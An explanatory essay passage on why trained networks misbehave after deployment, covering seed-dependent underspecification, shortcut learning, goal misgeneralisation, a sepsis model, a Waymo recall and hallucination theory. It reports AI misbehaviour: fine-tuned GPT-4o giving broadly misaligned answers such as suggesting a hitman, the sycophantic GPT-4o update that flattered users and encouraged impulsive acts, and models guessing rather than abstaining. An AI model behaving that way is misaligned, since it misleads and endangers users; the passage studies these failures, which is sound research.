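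In a smaller medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the starting weights. Performance varied more among the networks on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the new type. A similar test with ten classifiers of skin conditions was less conclusive. Performance varied among the classifiers more than chance would easily explain for only one of the four skin types examined (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

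D'Amour and colleagues also extended McCoy and colleagues' experiment by pretraining BERT five times and fine-tuning each copy 20 times. Results on the diagnostic sets depended on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. They also tested models on a related task, rating how similar two sentences are, and measured how strongly the ratings correlated with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was largely unrelated to a model's accuracy. A network could therefore be accurate without relying heavily on gender, but the training procedure did not ensure this.

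### Abilities that appear in some runs only

The seed can also determine whether a model acquires an ability at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and an incorrect rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb. Both rules turn "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" For "The dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the incorrect rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

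Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models in each setting and tested them on sentences that separate the two rules. In one setting, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The six-layer models applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they applied still depended on the random seed.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 80 different seeds, then continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or higher in all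 80 runs. The language-modelling loss formed a single smooth cluster, so it did not reveal the split in exam scores.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, suggest a mechanism. They studied ten runs at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The ability appeared suddenly, at different times in different runs, and coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that controls how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the ability appeared, they recovered most of the improvement.

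Seeds matter less in many other tests. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and experimental configuration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and the gap was above 0.16 in only about a tenth of cases. Three seeds are too few to rule out rare defects, though, since a defect that affects one run in ten has a 73% chance of being absent from all three. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds converged with each other faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones.

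Some of the measured variation comes from which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across random seeds, but the estimated standard deviation of the error on the distribution the test examples came from was only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected differences in error on that distribution.

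Seeds can also affect safety scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times in each of several settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models considerably more harmful in every case, and the seed changed only the size of the increase.

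### Shortcuts and wrong goals

Network B in the boat example is a case of shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on ordinary test data but fails on inputs where the intended rule would still work. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that shortcut learning underlies many of deep learning's problems. Real image classifiers also rely on backgrounds and textures. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites evidence that networks tend to learn easy features when these are enough to classify the training data. A network may learn a shortcut because the shortcut fits the data as well as the intended rule does, as with the boats, or because it improves the test score, as with the ink marks.

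Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but behaves as if it had the wrong goal. Suppose a cleaning robot learns to reach its charging station in rooms where the station is always in the north corner, and someone then moves the station. If the robot bumps into furniture, it has lost an ability, but if it steers skilfully to the empty north corner, it shows goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in agents trained on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels meant to encourage robust generalisation. The agents failed after slight changes to the games, though more varied training could reduce the problem.

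Incompetence and wrong goals need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of how the world works should reduce incompetent behaviour, but could make an agent with the wrong goal pursue it more effectively.

Rare counterexamples in training may not correct a wrong goal. If the station is in the north corner in 99% of the training rooms, a robot that always goes to that corner earns 99% of the possible reward. Training that stops slightly short of the best average reward can produce this robot, even though it fails completely in the other 1% of rooms. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward in an environment and the reward the agent gets. This objective would rule out the north-corner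 robot, because its regret is as large as possible in the rooms where it fails. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomised environments, although they did not always find the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al.) described this in a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code. According to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the training data consisted of 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers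 to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. One answer advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%.

Betley and colleagues found no similar effect when they trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. They also distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation, because the harmful answers do not serve any single goal.

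The 20% figure overstates how common such answers are. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers had selected the eight questions behind it because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both seeds, and three others with only one.

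Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, or personas, from its training text, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens the malicious ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused broad misalignment, so the effect is not specific to code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened individual persona features inside ordinary models and produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced these features to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

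Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model answered more harmfully when a question was closer to the fine-tuning data, as measured by the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. This correlation is between averages for groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. Rewriting the data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average even though the content stayed the same. The paper rejects the idea that the model switches to an evil persona.

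The two explanations are partly compatible. Vetter and colleagues' intervention is good evidence that persona features can cause harmful answers, while Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a persona that affects all questions equally. Standard test questions can therefore miss the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o models fine-tuned partly on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the same questions came with a coding template. Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained the apparent improvement.

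There is little evidence that poor local optima cause emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one fine-tuning task to look for other minima. They found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Stopping training earlier seems more promising than looking for other minima. Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment in seven cases with open models. In five of these, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues are more sceptical of early stopping, based on experiments with a smaller Qwen model.

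### More varied data and larger models

An obvious objection is that all these problems come from narrow data, and that a large enough collection of photographs would include boats on trailers. In the two-weight network, even a few such photographs make a difference. If shape and background conflict in 1% of the training examples, the loss becomes

0.99(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 0.01(w₁ − w₂ − 1)².

The loss has only one minimum, at (1, 0), where the network uses shape alone, but the network learns slowly from the rare examples. When training starts at (0.1, 0.3) with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.013 after ten steps, but the network doesn't classify the conflicting examples correctly until step 46. The data need to include cases in which the rules disagree, so adding more photographs of boats on water would not help. However, developers cannot list every pair of features that happens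 to coincide in their data.

Scale helped in several of the experiments above. BiT was twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, and two BiT runs disagreed on 25% of those images, compared with 51% for two ResNet-50 runs. Larger language models learned the exam format and the repetition task more reliably.

In other cases, larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones, or were less consistent. BiT's results varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast, and the six-layer grammar models still split between two rules. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of emergent misalignment across 13 models, and only models they estimated to have more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect consistently. More varied data can remove a particular ambiguity, but where the data still fit more than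 one rule, a larger model may learn a wrong one and apply it more consistently.

### What a test score leaves open

Premise 2 is true whether or not premise 1 is. A network can reach a global optimum in training, pass a held-out test and still be wrong on half the inputs it receives after deployment.

Developers can reduce this risk by testing for the distribution shifts they foresee. They can also train several networks with different seeds and look for inputs on which the networks' outputs differ, but this will miss errors that all the networks make because they learned the same shortcut. The experiments with image classifiers suggest that these shared errors can be much more common than errors that depend on the seed. Researchers chose many of these tests because they expected networks to fail them, so the error rates are not estimates of how often systems fail in ordinary use.

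## Tracing errors in deployed systems to their causes

An error in a deployed system looks the same whether training stopped at a poor local optimum, the input was unlike the training data, or the training labels were wrong. These problems have different remedies, so a developer who assumes the wrong cause may pay for a longer training run that doesn't fix the error. A few measurements can distinguish most causes, but they require access to the network, its training data and labelled examples from where the system is used.

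### Tests for each cause

Suppose a railway company uses a network to find cracks in photographs of rails. The labels come from repair records, so any rail that workers replaced is labelled "cracked". On a line the company has just taken over, the network's answers disagree with the records for 20% of the photographs. The table shows which observation points to each cause and what the developer finds in this example.

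| Candidate cause | Observation that points to it | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in surrounding software | The network does better on the same inputs outside the product | 20% error in use, 16% in the laboratory |
| Distribution shift | Error is higher on data from the place of use than on fresh data from the training source | 16% against 7% |
| Poor generalisation | Error is higher on fresh data from the training source than on the training data | 7% against 4% |
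| Poor optimisation | A longer or restarted run reaches a lower training loss | Training error falls from 4% to 3% |
| Wrong labels | An independent check contradicts the labels | 180 of the 300 remaining errors |
| Irreducible uncertainty | The input does not contain the answer | 90 of the 300 remaining errors |
| Wrong loss | The loss is low but the outcome is bad | Missed cracks count no more than false alarms |

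The developer first runs the network in a laboratory on the stored photographs from the new line. The error rate is 16%, compared with 20% in the deployed system. The network and the photographs are the same, so the other four percentage points must come from the rest of the system, such as a program that shrinks the images badly.

The error rate on fresh photographs from the old lines, which supplied the training data, is 7%, nine points lower than on the new line. This difference suggests distribution shift if the old and new lines keep their records in the same way. If workers on the new line replace worn rails sooner, part of the difference comes from the labels. The error rate on the training photographs is 4%, so the generalisation gap is three points. This gap is unlikely to be chance, because with 2,000 fresh photographs the margin of error on the 7% is about one point.

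To test whether poor optimisation caused the errors, the developer retrains the network ten times, with new seeds and twice as many steps. The best run gets 3% of the training photographs wrong, so the original run had not found the best available weights. But the best run still gets 16% of the photographs from the new line wrong, so better optimisation would not have prevented the errors that prompted the investigation. A developer can attribute an error in deployment to optimisation only after finding a network that has a lower training loss and also avoids the error. If the ten runs had reached the same training loss but performed differently on the new line, the problem would be underspecification.

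The best run still gets 300 of the 10,000 training photographs wrong. Ultrasonic inspection shows that 180 of these rails had no crack. Workers had replaced them because they were worn, so the photographs were mislabelled and the network had classified them correctly. Another 90 had cracks below the surface, which no photograph could show, so the uncertainty is irreducible with a camera, though an ultrasonic sensor could reduce it. The remaining 30 are real mistakes, perhaps because the network is too small. If a larger network made fewer of these mistakes and also did better on new photographs, that would confirm this explanation.

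All these measurements can fail to reveal a wrong loss function, because the network can have a low error rate everywhere and still miss the cracks that derail trains.

The differences in the table can also depend on which fault the developer removes first, because badly shrunken images may do more harm on an unfamiliar line than on a familiar one. They are therefore not fixed shares of the errors.

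### A sepsis model outside its development data

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

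Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so random guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of only 0.63 in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital.

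A poor local optimum cannot explain the drop. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed S-shaped curve and is trained with a penalty on large weights. With the usual penalties, the loss of such a model is convex, so every local minimum is global. Overfitting is also unlikely because the model is so simple and had so much training data.

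Wrong labels are a more plausible cause. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. But hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss cases. The Michigan team instead used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Its evaluation therefore differed from Epic's in hospital, labels and timing, and we cannot tell from comparing them how much each difference contributed to the lower accuracy. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, only based on a different definition.

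Later studies came closer to separating these causes. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and which hospitals can train on their own data. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it silently at the Boston-based hospital group Mass General Brigham and compared its scores for 198,494 encounters with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending only on the definition. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC also fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which clinicians use when they suspect sepsis. There was no similar drop when they cut off the scores at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics.

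There is also good evidence of distribution shift. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Its coefficients were fixed and the researchers applied the same definition of sepsis everywhere, so the spread must come from differences in patients or hospital practice. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier comparison of nine hospitals, which found worse results where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

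The second version did better than the first at all four health systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But Epic had changed the type of model and addressed earlier problems with its method, and every site had tuned the model to local data, so it is unclear which change helped. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. Some of these errors may be irreducible because, as Singh points out, it is often unclear whether a patient has sepsis while the illness is still developing.

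The public evidence thus rules out a local optimum and supports both wrong labels and distribution shift as causes, but it does not show how much each contributed. Epic could estimate this by relabelling its original development data with a clinical definition of sepsis and scoring the first version of the model again. If the AUC on the relabelled data stayed near 0.8, the wrong labels would explain little of the drop at Michigan, whereas a fall to about 0.63 would mean they explain most of it.

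### Driverless taxis in construction zones

In 2026 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless travel on freeways. Waymo reported the recall to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in April, vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

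Waymo describes the defect as giving the wrong priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Failure to recognise cones and signs could come from poor generalisation, or from distribution shift if such layouts were rare in the training data. Wrong priorities could come from a wrong loss or a hand-written rule. The form's field for the cause of the defect is blank, and the form does not show which parts of the driving system are neural networks.

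Waymo could tell which of the two explanations is right by replaying the recorded sensor data. If the system had located the cones correctly and the vehicle drove between them anyway, recognition was not at fault. Even a completely successful fix would not show which change was necessary, and therefore which explanation is right, because Waymo made several changes at once. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned construction and made it possible to use remote assistance more.

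Waymo's other recent recalls are no more informative about training. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which concerns flooded roads, also leaves the cause field blank. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns vehicles that stopped for a school bus but moved off while its lights were still flashing. In that report, Waymo mentions features it had designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which suggests that a deliberate design choice may have played a part. For the construction zones, the record establishes only that recognition, priorities or both went wrong, which is not enough to confirm or rule out any cause in the table.

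### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the training.

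OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was similar in that it said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

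An example with invented numbers shows how reweighting can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, so even a search that found the global optimum would choose it.

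By the tests above, this is the clearest case of a wrong loss, because the model scored well but the outcome was bad. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. That trial was very unlikely to reveal the fault, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had shaped the reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

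This diagnosis still depends on OpenAI's own account, which the company calls an early assessment and which says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Training the same model without the new signal would show whether the flattery disappears, but OpenAI reports no such result.

### False statements from well-trained language models

Language models often produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such errors would occur even if the training text were free of errors and pretraining succeeded.

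Their argument compares making statements with judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from the training text, all of them true, and the other half are random picks from the set E of plausible false statements. A language model can take this quiz if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Let m be the share of the quiz that the model gets wrong, and |V| the number of valid statements. The share of errors in the model's own output is then at least

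2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

The model can fail the quiz in two ways, and both lead to errors in its output. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects true statements from the training text, those statements lie below the threshold, and a calibrated model must produce below-threshold statements as often as they appear in that text. The valid ones have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, and so at most |V|/|E| in total. The remaining probability must fall on false statements. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half the quiz.

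Suppose a model answers questions about birthdays, and 20% of the questions concern people whose birthdays never appeared in its training text. For these people it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects the true date along with the false ones. It gets everything else right, so m is 10%. If δ is zero, the bound is 20% minus 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual error rate is 19.9%, because a random guess is right one time in 365.

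The model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to the 20%. If the training text always gives a date, this would make δ 20%, and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors. However, pretraining discourages this solution. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, the loss can be lowered by multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a suitable factor, then rescaling the whole distribution so that it still adds up to one. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment is therefore not at a local minimum unless δ is zero.

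The false birthdays result from successful optimisation rather than from a poor local optimum, so training on the same data with a better optimiser would not remove them. A model that exactly matched the source of the text would make no errors, but training it would require an impractical amount of data. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, the false birthdays are estimation error.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how likely the next example is to concern a fact missing from the training text. The probability is roughly the share of past examples that occurred exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The precise theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the amount of data grows. With a share of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18%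 for a hundred million.

Kalai and colleagues recognise other causes, including errors in the training text, unfamiliar prompts and models unsuited to the task. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", in ten trials it answered either 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, reliably gave the correct answer, 1. If the two models had similar training data, missing information cannot explain V3's error. One obstacle is that such models receive tokens instead of single letters. R1 overcame this by spelling the word out.

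Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that many hallucinations survive because of how developers score models. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. They propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

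### Objections to the argument

The inequality applies to pretrained models, but deployed products have had further training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, notes that this training reduces hallucinations but makes models less calibrated. Poor calibration makes δ large, and the bound may then be zero or negative, so the inequality does not guarantee a minimum error rate for a deployed chatbot.

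Its main term is also hard to measure. Nobody can list every plausible falsehood in ordinary prose the way one can list the wrong dates for a birthday, so m is unknown for a real model. The theorem about facts that appear once avoids this difficulty by assuming that facts are random and independent. But many facts follow patterns, so a model may infer one it has never seen. *Innovation* (2026) describes a weaker assumption from the earlier work, under which some unseen statements may be more likely to be true than others, by up to a fixed factor.

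Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls the work entirely theoretical. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the work includes no experiment to separate its two proposed causes, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds causes that arise when the model is in use, such as ambiguous prompts and the method of choosing each word. A particular false answer from a chatbot could have any of these causes.

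Some researchers think Kalai and colleagues are too optimistic about remedies. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) holds that hallucination follows from the architecture of language models, so better incentives cannot eliminate it. It relies on a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can match every computable truth. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that falsehoods are unavoidable: a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The counterexample is convincing, though such a system would be far less useful than a chatbot. Xu and colleagues' proof shows that a model that always answers must fail on some inputs, but not that it fails often or on questions people ask.

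### Why nobody has traced an incident to a local optimum

As far as the public record shows, nobody has traced an incident in a deployed product to a local optimum. An investigator would have to show that training ended at or near a minimum, that the same network could reach a lower loss on the same data, and that the weights that reach this lower loss do not produce the error.

Outsiders can rarely attempt any of this. They see a product's outputs but usually not its training data, loss curves or training code, and often not its parameters. With all of these, they would still need to repeat the training, which even the developers of the largest models can rarely afford. The evidence may also disappear quickly, because companies replace faulty versions within days or weeks and often change the data, the reward and the surrounding software at the same time.

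Hardly anyone runs this test, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that local optima are harmless. A better reason to expect few such incidents is that the worst optimisation failures visibly raise the loss, so developers can catch them before release. A local optimum is more likely to reach users if it barely raises the average loss but causes large errors on rare inputs, as in Safran and Shamir's six-neuron student networks. Nobody knows how often large networks contain such errors.

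## What can be learned by inspecting parameter values

Somebody should be able to tell an inspector why any number in a conventional safety program has the value it has. According to Premise 3, a network's parameters are different, because nobody can tell by reading them whether training stopped at a poor setting or whether the network will be wrong on new inputs.

### Tracing a number to a requirement

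A machine might be required to stop when a person comes within 2 metres, a distance based on an analysis of how far the machine moves while braking. A programmer implements this requirement as a rule that stops the machine if the measured distance is less than 2. An inspector who finds 1.8 in the code instead has found an error without running the program.

A single neuron can do the same job by stopping the machine whenever wd + b is positive, where d is the distance. If w = −3.1 and b = 6.2, the machine stops below 2 metres. The inspector has to calculate this threshold from the two parameters, by dividing 6.2 by 3.1. If training had ended at b = 5.58 instead, the same calculation would give 1.8 metres, and the inspector would see the error.

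This no longer works when the input is a camera image. None of the inputs is a distance, so the network must infer from perhaps a million pixels whether someone is there and how far away they are. Thousands or millions of weights contribute to each output. Changing one slightly alters the outputs for many images, and no requirement specifies its value.

The IET guide notes that this also makes failures harder to investigate. Engineers can trace what a conventional system did back to a safety function, even if its requirements were incomplete. With a learned component, they may be unable to identify the missing case or explain the behaviour. This is partly because engineers design conventional protective functions around the ways a system can become dangerous, whereas a network learns mainly from normal operation, in which dangerous states should not occur. The guide accepts that engineers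 can check a learning algorithm against conventional standards, but the parameter values it produces have no link to a requirement.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why the usual approach to aviation software fails for neural networks. First, the approach needs a correct and complete specification for every piece of software, but a network's specification is usually a set of examples, which gives the right output only for those inputs. Second, even with a complete specification, training does not guarantee that the network meets it, so it may be impossible to verify that the network behaves exactly as expected.

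One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original design looks up its advice in tables. For each combination of the previous advice and six measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, the tables give one of five answers, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, which was too much for existing aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 networks to approximate them in about 3 megabytes.

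Few networks have such a complete specification. An inspector who doubts the table's advice for a particular encounter can find the entry and correct it. The networks take up less than a six-hundredth of the table's space, so they cannot store a separate number for each encounter, and each weight affects the advice for many encounters.

### No correct value to compare with

An inspector cannot check a weight against a single correct value, because many different parameter settings produce the same function. If we reorder the neurons in a hidden layer and keep each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights attached to it, the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. This changes the list of parameters without changing the network's function. Ten neurons can be ordered in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways, so a network with one such layer has that many equivalent settings.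 With two such layers, the number is about 13 trillion. In a ReLU network, the weights can also be rescaled without changing the function, which gives infinitely many more.

These symmetries are only a minor obstacle. An inspector could rescale every neuron so that its vector of incoming weights has length 1, and then sort the neurons by their biases. Most equivalent settings would then look the same. Conventional programs have similar symmetries, because a programmer can rename variables or rearrange independent functions without changing what the program does.

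Networks trained with different random seeds normally compute somewhat different functions, as did the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned. Sorting or rescaling their parameters therefore cannot make them identical, and none of them is the correct one against which to check the others. An engineer can still compare the parameters in a product with those in the tested version, which would reveal a copying error or later tampering, but not a fault that arose in training.

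Conventional software, like a trained network's weights, has no single correct version. Two programmers given the same requirement will write different programs, and an inspector can accept both after following how each one meets it. Inspectors therefore cannot verify a network by comparing each weight with a correct value, but the lack of such values does not stop them from verifying it by working out how it functions.

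### A robust and a fragile network

Bastounis and colleagues proved by construction that a robust network and a fragile one can both have zero loss and almost identical parameters. A version with four inputs shows how the construction works.

The examples of class 1 are the 16 corners of a four-dimensional cube, the points whose coordinates are all either 0.5 or −0.5. The examples of class 0 have at least one coordinate above 0.7 or below −0.7, as in (1, 0, 0, 0). All examples lie at a distance of 1 from the origin, and each class makes up half the data. A clear gap separates the classes, so the task looks easy.

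The fragile network outputs 1 if all four coordinates lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. It needs eight hidden neurons, two for each input. For the first input, one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.5), which is positive only when x₁ is above 0.5, and the other computes ReLU(−x₁ − 0.5), which is positive only when x₁ is below −0.5. The output neuron adds up all eight results, negates the sum, and applies a hard threshold, giving 1 if the value is zero and 0 if it is negative.

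This network classifies every example correctly, so its loss is zero on any training or test set from this source. But every class 1 example lies exactly on the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. A tiny random change to such an example leaves the answer unchanged only if it moves none of the four coordinates outwards, which has a probability of 1 in 16. With 20 inputs instead of four, the probability is about one in a million.

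The robust network has the same architecture but uses limits of −0.6 and 0.6. It also classifies every example correctly, and no change shorter than 0.1 affects its answer on any of them. Both networks have zero loss, so training and testing on this source give no reason to prefer the robust one.

The hidden weights are 1 or −1 in both networks, and the biases are −0.5 in the fragile network and −0.6 in the robust one. As in the earlier example with a single input, multiplying all these weights and biases by a small enough positive number makes the two networks' parameter values as close as we like without changing any answers.

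An inspector could tell the robust network from the fragile one even though their parameters are close. The robust network's biases are always 20% larger in magnitude, and the inspector could find either network's boundary by dividing a bias by a weight, just as for the neuron that stops the machine. These two networks are unusually easy to read. The theorem is weaker evidence against inspecting parameters than against trusting a network because its loss is zero or because its parameters are close to those of a robust network. Penalising large weights in training does not help, since shrinking all the weights and biases together leaves the boundary where it was.

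Another part of the theorem is a bigger problem for inspection. Bastounis and colleagues change the data source by moving a few of the corners outwards until they lie exactly on the robust network's boundary. With 20 input variables and one moved corner, about one input in two million is unstable. A test set of 10,000 examples has a 99.5% chance of missing that corner, and the network is then robust on every example in the set. Even an inspector who had worked out the boundary's exact position would miss the problem unless they also knew that the source produces inputs there. The parameters alone therefore cannot show whether a network is wrong or fragile in use, because that also depends on its inputs.

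The theorem relies on artificial data sources in which half of all inputs fall on isolated points that lie on the boundary. It also relies on a hard threshold, which makes the loss depend only on the final 0 or 1. Most classifiers instead output a probability, and their training loss penalises uncertainty. An example on the boundary would get a probability of 50% and a loss well above zero, so training would tend to move the boundary away from it. The theorem also does not cover networks with classical S-shaped activation functions. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that training on slightly altered copies of each example might help, but with many inputs there are far too many possible alterations to check.

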